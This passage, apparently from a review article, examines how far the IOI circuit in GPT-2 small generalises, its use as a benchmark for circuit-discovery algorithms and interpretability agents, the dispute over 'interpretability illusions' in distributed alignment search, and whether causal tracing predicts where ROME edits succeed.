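| McGrath and colleagues | Chinchilla 7B | Only the dropout conjecture |
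| Rushing and Nanda | Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama | Head labels |
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-2 small and eight others | Task and head labels |
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 small for the IOI analysis | Task and proposed circuit |
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Task and proposed circuit |

The dropout conjecture is the exception, because testing it required models with a different training history from GPT-2's. The study by McGrath and colleagues is therefore a test on another network, not a reanalysis.

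The two feature studies also required training new networks, called sparse autoencoders, on GPT-2's activations. Ge and colleagues took about 20 hours on one GPU to train each one. Kissane and colleagues published their autoencoders, so others can examine the same features without repeating the training.

McDougall and colleagues ran all their experiments in TransformerLens, a later version of the library on which the IOI code was built.

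## Whether the IOI circuit holds on other prompts and can serve as a benchmark

Wang and colleagues measured their circuit on sentences in which one name appears twice and the other once. Their proposed algorithm discards the repeated name, so it should have no answer when both names are repeated. They tested this on the full model by inserting a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives her something. As a control, they inserted a sentence about John instead.

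| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of correct name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the correct name | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |
| Extra mention of the wrong name | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. Knowing the circuit therefore helped predict a weakness in the model, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

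The model still preferred the correct name in 76.6% of the sentences that repeat both names, and the proposed algorithm does not explain how. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". That cannot happen in the original sentences, which mention Mary only once before the answer. Wang and colleagues did not run the isolated circuit on the new sentences.

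### The circuit on prompts that should defeat it

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, did run it. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the correct name twice, because a remark such as "Mary was happy" comes before John gives her the drink. TripleIO prompts add another sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", so the correct name appears more often than the wrong one. They tested 200 prompts of each type:

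| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 89.5% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 128.5% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 258.6% |

The full model did worse with each extra mention of Mary, as expected if it relies on detecting repeated names. The isolated circuit did about as well on TripleIO as on the original prompts, although it should have failed on TripleIO if it followed the algorithm.

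Nainani and colleagues trace this success to the way researchers isolate a circuit. The published circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at the second "John". To test the circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, including these heads' activity at the second "Mary". The isolated circuit therefore detects that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", and the circuit outputs "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject.

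The attention of individual heads supports this explanation. On DoubleIO prompts, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model. In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend much more to "John" in both the full model and the circuit, which may be why the full model still tends to answer correctly.

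Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching experiments to find out how the full model handles these prompts. The heads with the largest effects were the same as before, but the original circuit lacked connections from the later mentions of "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads. Adding 10 connections to the original 110 for DoubleIO, and 20 for TripleIO, lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.621 and 0.974, which is 77% and 79% of the full model's. The new circuits are therefore closer to the model than the original circuit was on these prompts, but less close than the original circuit was on the original prompts.

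All 26 heads in the original circuit also appear in the new ones, partly because Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding connections to the original. The path patching results are better evidence that the model reuses these heads, since path patching could have found other heads with large effects but did not.

It remains unclear what determines which of two repeated names the model suppresses. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit performed better when "Mary" came first in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 determines this, because it attends mostly to whichever name came first. But under the original account of the circuit, a stronger record of "Mary" should help the model detect that "Mary" is repeated and suppress it, which would make performance worse. Nainani and colleagues leave the details to future work.

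### Circuits found on one kind of prompt and tested on another

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* took a different approach. It searched for a new circuit on each of seven variants of the IOI task and tested whether that circuit worked on the others. The variants included sentences with an extra mention of the correct name, sentences with three people, and sentences that replace the names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y".

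The study measures faithfulness relative to a baseline, which it subtracts from both the circuit's and the full model's logit difference. The baseline is the logit difference when every component takes its activation from an altered prompt, in which a random third name replaces the second "John". A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the baseline. Each circuit contains the 5% of the model's edges that an algorithm ranked highest, using 600 prompts of one variant. The table shows scores for GPT-2 small on 200 new prompts of each type:

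| Circuit found on | Two names | Extra mention | Letters | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, both orders | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Extra mention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Three people | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Two names, BABA order only | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The researchers test whether a circuit transfers by comparing its score on the new prompts with the score of the circuit found on those prompts. The transfer fails if the first score falls short by more than chance variation in the test prompts could easily produce. For example, the two-name circuit scores 0.56 on letters and the letter circuit scores 0.83. This transfer fails because the shortfall is 27 points, and chance could easily produce only 4.

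The researchers compared seven pairs of variants in GPT-2 small. Six transferred in only one direction, and the seventh, names and letters, transferred in neither. Across the study's four tasks and three models, 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways, 86 one way and 7 neither way. The researchers treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task.

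However, the letter prompts change more than the names. They end in "gave a drink to Person", and "Person" has already appeared three times, each time followed by a letter. The model could use what followed "Person" earlier, a cue that the ordinary prompts lack, which would make a different circuit less surprising.

One-way transfer is weaker evidence, because the circuit found on a prompt variant is often not the best one for that variant. On extra-mention prompts, the circuit found only on BABA sentences scores 0.89, while the extra-mention circuit scores 0.56. The BABA circuit also beats the three-person circuit on three-person prompts. A low score can therefore mean that the algorithm picked poor edges, even if the model uses the same mechanism on every variant.

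A slower algorithm, which measures each edge's effect by patching it instead of estimating it from gradients, gave a clearer result. Its two-name circuit scored 0.95 on prompts with an extra mention, compared with 0.92 for the circuit found on those prompts, and transfer in the other direction did not lower the score either. This fits Nainani and colleagues' finding that the model reuses the same heads when both names repeat. Names and letters still failed to transfer, with shortfalls of 28 and 29 points.

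### What counts as a correct answer

The same study reports that GPT-2 small gets 98.8% of ABBA sentences right but only 68.4% of those with an extra mention and 60.8% of those with three people. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) found that the model also makes many errors on sentences that look ordinary. The model's accuracy on 300 IOI prompts was 79.7%, compared with 99.3% in the original paper.

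The two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the correct name had a higher logit than the wrong one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the sentence with its most probable tokens and counted a success only if the first word was the correct name. If the correct name is "Mary", a model that gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 30% and "John" 2% passes the original test but fails the newer one. Many such cases are possible, since the correct name's probability averaged 49% in the original paper. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their accuracy as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the original 99.3% is the share of prompts on which the correct name had a higher logit than the wrong one.

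Most of the failures were on prompts about "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these 45 prompts (93.3%), compared with 19 of 255 (7.5%) for the other seven objects. In five runs with newly generated prompts, the failure rate for keys ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%. This is probably because "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car", although Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report which words the model produced instead. They say that their objects came from the original paper's list, but the original templates introduce every object with "a", which does not fit "the keys".

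Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish failures from successes. The best one had the automatic label "cryptographic keys" and was active on 42 of the 61 failed prompts but only 3 of the 239 successful ones. Removing it from the activations did not improve accuracy on the keys prompts, which went from 3 correct answers out of 45 to 2. This is evidence against the explanation suggested by the label, that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys. In four of the five runs, a different feature ranked first. Moghadasi and Ghaderi concluded that the feature is only correlated with the failures.

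The IOI circuit only has to choose between two names, so these failures do not contradict it. But explaining why GPT-2 small completes a sentence with "Mary" also requires explaining why it produces a name at all, and the keys prompts suggest that this step can fail separately.

### The circuit as an answer key

Researchers who develop algorithms for finding circuits need test cases where the circuit is already known, and the IOI circuit became one of the most common. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to evaluate their algorithm ACDC and two alternatives.

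As ACDC works backwards through the model, it replaces the value on one edge at a time with the value from an altered prompt. It then measures how much further the output moves from the full model's, using the KL divergence D. It removes the edge for good if

D(without the edge) − D(with the edge) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold removes more edges and leaves a smaller circuit.

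To grade the result, Conmy and colleagues treated every edge as a yes-or-no question. They calculated the share of the published circuit's edges that the algorithm found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Repeating this for many thresholds gives a curve, and the area under the curve summarises it. An area of 1 is a perfect score and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. The table shows how the scores for the IOI circuit depend on what the algorithms try to preserve and what they use as a replacement value:

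| Quantity preserved, replacement value | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full output, altered prompt | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference, altered prompt | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Full output, zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |

ACDC is the best of the three algorithms in the top row and close to chance in the bottom row, although the IOI circuit used as the correct answer is the same throughout. One score against that circuit is therefore not enough to rank the algorithms.

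Conmy and colleagues warn that researchers who find circuits by hand probably include some irrelevant edges and miss important ones, so the "ground-truth" used to score algorithms is "not 100% reliable". An algorithm that finds a genuine edge missing from the published circuit loses points for it. This is a realistic concern for IOI, since the original completeness tests had already shown that the circuit was missing something.

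Researchers also have to translate the published circuit into a list of edges, and the result depends on how they divide up the model. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit, while Nainani and colleagues count 110.

Comparison with the published circuit can still reveal weaknesses in circuit-finding algorithms. When the goal was to preserve the logit difference, the algorithms missed the negative name movers, because removing those heads increases the difference. ACDC found them only when it used the full output and a very low threshold. A test that rewards small circuits with a high logit difference would not have exposed this omission.

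Later work has continued to use the published circuit as a benchmark. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) refers to the published attention-head circuits as "canonical ground-truths". *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks its versions of six algorithms by comparing their top heads with the published ones. The stated aim is to confirm that they find the right components "and not merely a high-scoring subgraph". This use is sensible because a faulty implementation would probably miss the name movers, and a developer can notice this without assuming that the published list is complete.

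### Models that can recite the circuit

A newer use of the IOI circuit is to test AI systems that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives a list of a circuit's components and 20 example prompts. For each component, it proposes hypotheses, runs experiments such as activation patching, and describes the component's role. GPT-5 then tries to match each description to one in the original paper on that circuit.

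Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuit analyses, including one of the IOI circuit, for which they used 18 heads. The agent's descriptions often matched the published ones, though not perfectly. A simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in one step did about as well.

They then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it any experimental results. It named every published head in five of the seven classes, along with their roles. Its only clear mistake in these lists was to add two heads to the duplicate token class. GPT-5, which was grading the descriptions, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Claude's knowledge had not been obvious from the agent's normal work, because the agent never mentioned that it recognised the task and most of its descriptions did not use the paper's terms.

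To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

The agent's accuracy changed little up to an α of 0.7 and then dropped substantially. Memory alone therefore cannot explain its performance, since scrambling should make little difference to an agent that is only reciting. The stable accuracy up to 0.7 is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the real pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

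Another difficulty, besides memorisation, is that Claude could guess a plausible algorithm for a task whose published circuit it did not claim to know. Published descriptions can also be doubtful. In a version of the IOI circuit for Pythia-160M, earlier researchers labelled head 2.6 a previous token head, but on 150 passages of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the label.

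Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no published descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used the size of the change as a distance between heads and scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how well it puts similar heads together. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published classes scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. This gives the published classes some support that does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the heads. The test can show whether the members of a class are interchangeable, but not whether the class is described correctly.

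### A claim about 15 templates or about a task

Nainani and colleagues' results can count for or against the IOI circuit, depending on what the circuit is supposed to explain. On a narrow reading, the circuit is a claim about the sentences Wang and colleagues generated from their templates. They defined its performance as an average over those sentences and excluded connections that had little effect there. The connections from a second "Mary" could not have had an effect, because no sentence contained one. Under this reading, their absence is a limit of the circuit's scope, and the circuit's score on DoubleIO prompts does not show whether the original claim was correct.

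On a broader reading, a good circuit should also work on other sentences that pose the same problem. The proposed algorithm supports this expectation because it is defined in terms of names and repetition, not templates. Wang and colleagues relied on the same expectation when they used the circuit to predict that a second "Mary" would confuse the model. A circuit that held only for 15 templates would also do little to explain how GPT-2 small handles names in ordinary text.

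The evidence favours extending the claim about the IOI circuit's heads to other prompts, but not the claims about its connections and algorithm. When both names repeat, the same heads matter, but the published connections are insufficient and the three-step algorithm gives no answer. Good performance on new prompts is also not enough to show that a circuit extends to them. On TripleIO, the isolated circuit's logit difference was more than twice the model's because the test had removed the information that makes the task hard.

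*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* gives another reason for caution about broad circuits. The researchers mixed IOI prompts with an unrelated task, continuing a repeated list of names, and searched for a single circuit in GPT-2 small:

| Circuit found on | Score on IOI | Score on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Repeated lists only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.63 | 0.63 |

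The mixed circuit works on both tasks, but 71% of its edges belong to only one of the two separate circuits. It seems to combine two mechanisms, which can't be seen from its scores. Searching on more varied IOI prompts could likewise produce a circuit that works on all of them without revealing a common procedure.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* recommends grouping prompts by the edges that matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. The model's behaviour would then determine the range of prompts a circuit covers, rather than a task name chosen in advance. Researchers would still have to work out what the prompts in a group have in common, and the paper has no general method for assigning a new prompt to the right group.

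## A direction that changes the output from a layer the IOI circuit barely uses

The IOI circuit can also help check methods that look for directions instead of heads. A direction can be more precise than a head, since most heads in GPT-2 small have several roles, but there are infinitely many directions to choose from. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) tested a method that chooses directions by their effect on the output. The method found a direction that seemed to carry the position of the repeated name in an MLP layer that plays a negligible part in the circuit.

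### Searching for a direction by its effect

The method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. Ordinary activation patching replaces everything a head or layer computes at a position, which usually includes several kinds of information. DAS replaces only the part that lies along one or a few directions, and uses gradient descent to find the directions that work best.

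Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The signal only has to distinguish whether the repeated name came first or second, so a single direction could be enough to represent it. A typical pair of prompts is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary" in place of "Mary and John".

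If a direction carries the position signal, patching along it between these two sentences should make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching between two sentences with the same name order should not change the model's preference for the correct name. DAS adjusted the direction on several hundred pairs until the patches came as close as possible to producing both results. This training uses only the model's final output, so it doesn't depend on which heads or layers the model normally uses for the task.

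Let act_A and act_B be the activations of some component on two sentences, and let v be a direction of length 1. The projections p_A = v·act_A and p_B = v·act_B measure how far each activation extends along v. Patching from A into B replaces p_B with p_A and leaves everything else in act_B unchanged:

patched act_B = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

### How two unrelated directions can pass as one

A patch along v can change the output only if two conditions are met. The two activations must differ along v, since otherwise p_A − p_B is zero, and later parts of the model must respond to changes along v. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these two properties from different sources:

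v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The value along the disconnected direction differs between the two sentences, but no later part of the model uses it. The dormant direction affects the output, but its value is about the same for both sentences. The two directions are at right angles, and dividing by √2 gives v a length of 1.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the rest of the model uses only the second. Let act_A = (2, 0), act_B = (−2, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections onto v are p_A = √2 and p_B = −√2, so the patch adds 2√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2) to act_B, which gives (0, 2). The rest of the model now receives a 2, although the second number was 0 for both sentences.

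| Part of the activation patched from A into B | Result | Number the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| First number | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Only the part along v | (0, 2) | 2 |

Replacing one part of the activation has an effect even though replacing the whole activation does not. In general, patching along an equal mix of the disconnected and dormant directions moves the activation along the dormant direction by half the difference between the two sentences' activations along the disconnected direction. No other mix moves it further, so a search for the largest effect should weight the two directions about equally.

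MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations, three quarters of the total, don't affect the layer's output. Researchers can calculate these dimensions exactly from the layer's weights, so they can split any direction into a disconnected part and a connected part.

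### The MLP direction and the residual stream direction

Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8 (counted from 0) at the final "to". This layer comes after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found that the task hardly depends on it.

For comparison, they also ran DAS on the residual stream just after layer 8 and calculated a third direction from the circuit itself. This is the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, averaged over many sentences.

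They measured success by the percentage of the logit difference that a patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name tends to have the higher logit. The test sentences used a template, names, objects and places that did not appear in training.

| Patched at the final "to" | Logit difference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
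| MLP direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of the MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of the residual stream direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Direction calculated from the name movers | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The MLP direction behaves much like v in the example with two numbers. Patching along it removes nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the entire layer slightly increases the difference. The direction loses about 70% of its effect without its disconnected part. Activations differ much more between the two name orders along the disconnected part than along the connected part.

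In the residual stream, by contrast, the connected part keeps about 90% of the effect. "Connected" is an approximation here, because every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component. Makelov and colleagues counted as connected only the 192 of 768 dimensions that the three name movers can read when they determine where to attend.

Two further results indicate that the model uses the direction DAS found in the residual stream. The direction's cosine similarity with the one calculated from the name movers is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, even though DAS used no information about the name movers. The S-inhibition heads also write to it, as expected from the published circuit.

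Where a patch is applied matters because everything computed in earlier layers at the final "to" passes through the residual stream. A patch in an MLP layer can add a second route alongside the one the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking how a direction changes the output as well as whether it does.

### Why such directions could be common

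Suppose one component writes a signal to the residual stream and another reads it several layers later. An MLP layer in between also receives the signal, so its neurons can vary with it, including in dimensions that don't affect the layer's output. The layer can usually also write to the direction that the later component reads, even if it never does so in normal use. The layer can therefore have both a disconnected and a dormant direction, whatever it normally computes.

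If this is right, the layer's learned weights should hardly matter. To test this, Makelov and colleagues created an MLP layer with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as the real layer's. They ran DAS on the random layer while leaving the real one in place, and added to the real layer's output only the change that the patch caused in the random layer's output. The direction they found reduced the logit difference even more than the one in the trained layer.

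The result with random weights is the strongest evidence against treating the MLP direction as part of how GPT-2 small does the task, since training had not shaped those weights to carry name positions. The argument that such directions are common is less secure, because Makelov and colleagues demonstrated them in only two settings, the IOI task and factual recall.

They also discuss another interpretation, in which the MLP layer contains two meaningful directions whose contributions cancel. In the example with two numbers, (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which contribute 1 and −1 to the number the model reads. The patch along v replaces the first contribution and leaves the second, so they no longer cancel. Both interpretations fit the arithmetic equally well, and patching the whole layer cannot distinguish them.

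Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely, partly because of the random weights. They also think it would be surprising if every MLP layer between two communicating heads contained strong signals that canceled almost exactly. But they acknowledge that components sometimes work against each other, as the negative name movers do, and that they are assuming heads and MLP layers are the right units of explanation.

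### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effect is a fact about the geometry of activations, which a method for understanding networks should be able to discover. A layer's activations vary with its inputs, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid the directions that later components ignore. Both a good explanation and ordinary patching of single neurons can therefore involve a direction with a large disconnected part.

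They support this with a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the input to the output, the first is disconnected, and the second is dormant. Patching the third number from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along the sum of the first two directions also gives 5.

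Wu and colleagues applied the test for illusions to the third number, which both sides regard as the correct explanation. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a connected part of (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched with this vector, the output rose only from 1 to 1.8, so the correct direction lost 80% of its effect and failed the test.

However, this result depends on the length of the vector. The formula for patching assumes a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than that. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales such vectors, and write that this makes the problem worse. In this network, though, rescaling the connected part restores the full effect:

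| Direction | Output after patching along it | Connected part, not rescaled | Connected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third number | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Sum of the first two directions | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

After rescaling, both the correct direction and the suspicious one pass the test. Without rescaling, the correct direction does worse than the suspicious one. The test therefore cannot distinguish them in the toy network, which supports the reply's broader point that the test does not reliably define an illusion. The test fails here because the network has a single output, so the connected parts of all directions differ only in length. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, and there the test did give different results for different directions.

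Wu and colleagues also dispute that DAS found anything in the MLP layer. They judge a direction by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches that produce the predicted answer. In their own work, they regularly see values much higher than the MLP direction's 4%, such as about 85% in a study of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task. They interpret such a low value as a failure to find any relevant structure, so a researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled.

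They add that a patch can remove a large share of the logit difference without changing anything important. For example, lowering the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the logit difference, but the model still gives the same answer.

That warning about the measure is fair, but GPT-2 small is rarely so undecided on this task. Its average logit difference in these experiments was about 3.3. Removing 46.7% of that would leave about 1.8, making the correct name six times as probable as the wrong one instead of 27 times. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because four heads write the position signal and mainly three read it. Three components with this effect could together reverse the answer, even if none could alone.

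The reply's own experiments illustrate the same difficulty with IIA, since a component can have a low IIA and still play a real role in the task. Wu and colleagues ran DAS on GPT-2 small and obtained nearly the same results, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. When they ran it on the output of each attention head in layer 8 separately, the IIA was always 0%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, the two S-inhibition heads in this layer, had an IIA below 20% even when combined. Yet leaving either of them out of the full set of heads caused the largest drops.

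Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence that the disconnected part differs more between name orders. They warn against drawing causal conclusions from such correlations, and cite Huang and colleagues' finding that neurons can correlate with a concept without affecting how GPT-2 XL uses it. Their objection weakens this supporting evidence, but not the patching results or the experiment with random weights.

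Both groups agree that the MLP direction exists and that patching along it affects the output, but they disagree about whether that is enough to explain the model. The direction is a legitimate finding about how the network responds to interventions. On how GPT-2 small normally predicts a name, however, the evidence favours Makelov and colleagues, since the effect relies mostly on variation that doesn't affect the rest of the model until someone intervenes.

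Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). That version keeps the word "illusion" and does not discuss the reply in its main text, but it attributes the problem to naive uses of the method and suggests that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

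Later work has kept using trained directions. The ones that did best in the 2025 benchmark MIB came from the residual stream, where a patch is less likely to open a second route. Even so, a high IIA alone does not show that the model relies on a direction in normal use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Nanda and Geiger later co-wrote, advises confirming probe results by means such as interventions, but with the MLP direction the intervention itself needed checking.

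### Locating facts in order to edit them

A similar question comes up when researchers change a model's weights instead of its activations. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which uses three runs:

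1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that it usually no longer predicts "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 of 48 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts when the model processes the subject's last token.

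To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact by changing the output matrix W of a single MLP layer:

new W = W + abᵀ

For an activation x, the change adds (b·x)a to the layer's output. The dot product b·x measures how strongly x resembles the model's activation for the subject, and a is what the layer should add for that subject. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris, ROME sets a so that the model predicts "Paris", and b so that the edit affects other inputs as little as possible. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

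Meng and colleagues took the success of such edits as support for their account of where facts are stored. They conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, and did not claim that each fact has its own layer.

### Location barely predicts where edits work

If editing works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, it should work best in the layers where causal tracing locates that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used the tracing method, editing method and dataset from Meng and colleagues, mainly on GPT-J, a 28-layer language model with 6 billion weights.

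They selected 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one through the model's MLP layers. Many appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. For example, some had their strongest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues then edited every fact separately in nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score:

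rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer before and after the edit. A score of 1 means the model has become certain of that answer. The score averaged 99% in layer 6, the default for GPT-J, and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last.

In layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing suggested that the layer stored the fact. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

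| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect for that fact in the edited layer | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Nearly all edits outside the last layer succeeded, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. The choice of layer probably explains so much of the variation in success mainly because it identifies the edits in the last layer, which often failed. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other measures of success, such as whether the new answer carried over to paraphrases, and with GPT-2 XL, another dataset and another method of locating facts.

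They also tried to make editing more like tracing. In four variants of the task, they erased a fact, strengthened it, replaced the answer with the one the model gives for a noisy subject, or trained the model to give the correct answer despite the noise. They repeated these with several editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

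The largest contribution came from the variant that most resembles causal tracing, in which the model is trained to give the correct answer despite the noise. Even in that variant, choosing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results for each fact.

The results from Hase and colleagues mean that a successful edit in a layer is not good evidence that the fact was stored there. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact, only some of them do, and an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Causal tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer.

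This is close to what Meng and colleagues conjectured about the middle layers, so the two papers conflict less than they may seem to. Hase and colleagues still found their own explanation puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters the residual stream.

### How an edit can work without replacing a stored fact

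Makelov and colleagues proposed a mechanism that could explain this puzzle. A ROME edit adds (b·x)a to an MLP layer's output, and a patch along a direction v adds (p_A − p_B)Wv. Both add a fixed vector scaled by a number computed from activations. That number can depend on a direction that normally has no effect on the layer's output. An MLP layer that receives information about the Space Needle can therefore be edited to add "Paris", whether or not it previously contributed "Seattle".

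To test the connection, Makelov and colleagues took ROME edits of GPT-2 XL and looked for an intervention on a single direction with nearly the same effect. Ordinary patching was too restrictive, so they allowed a direction of any length and set the projection to zero instead of copying it from another sentence. In layers 20 to 35, the edits and the interventions had very similar rewrite scores and disturbed the model overall by very similar amounts. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

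The conference version describes an experiment with 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that they could patch to make the model give the second landmark's city for the first. The patches often succeeded, but removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated their effect, and patching the entire MLP layer did almost nothing. For each such patch, a ROME-style edit can make the same change to the layer's output at the last token of the subject.

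Wu and colleagues criticise this experiment for training and testing each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may only have learned to return one particular answer, and they doubt that it would work for other facts. This is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a typical use of DAS, but it matters less for the comparison with ROME, which also creates a separate edit for every fact.

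Editing is meant to change the model, so an edit can use a dormant route without being flawed. Makelov and colleagues use "illusion" only for the inference that the fact must have been stored in the edited layer. Their experiments show how an edit can succeed when the fact is not stored there, but not that this happened in each case Hase and colleagues studied. Makelov and colleagues found the close match with ROME in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, mostly later than the middle layers where tracing had located the facts, and did not compare it with tracing results for individual facts.
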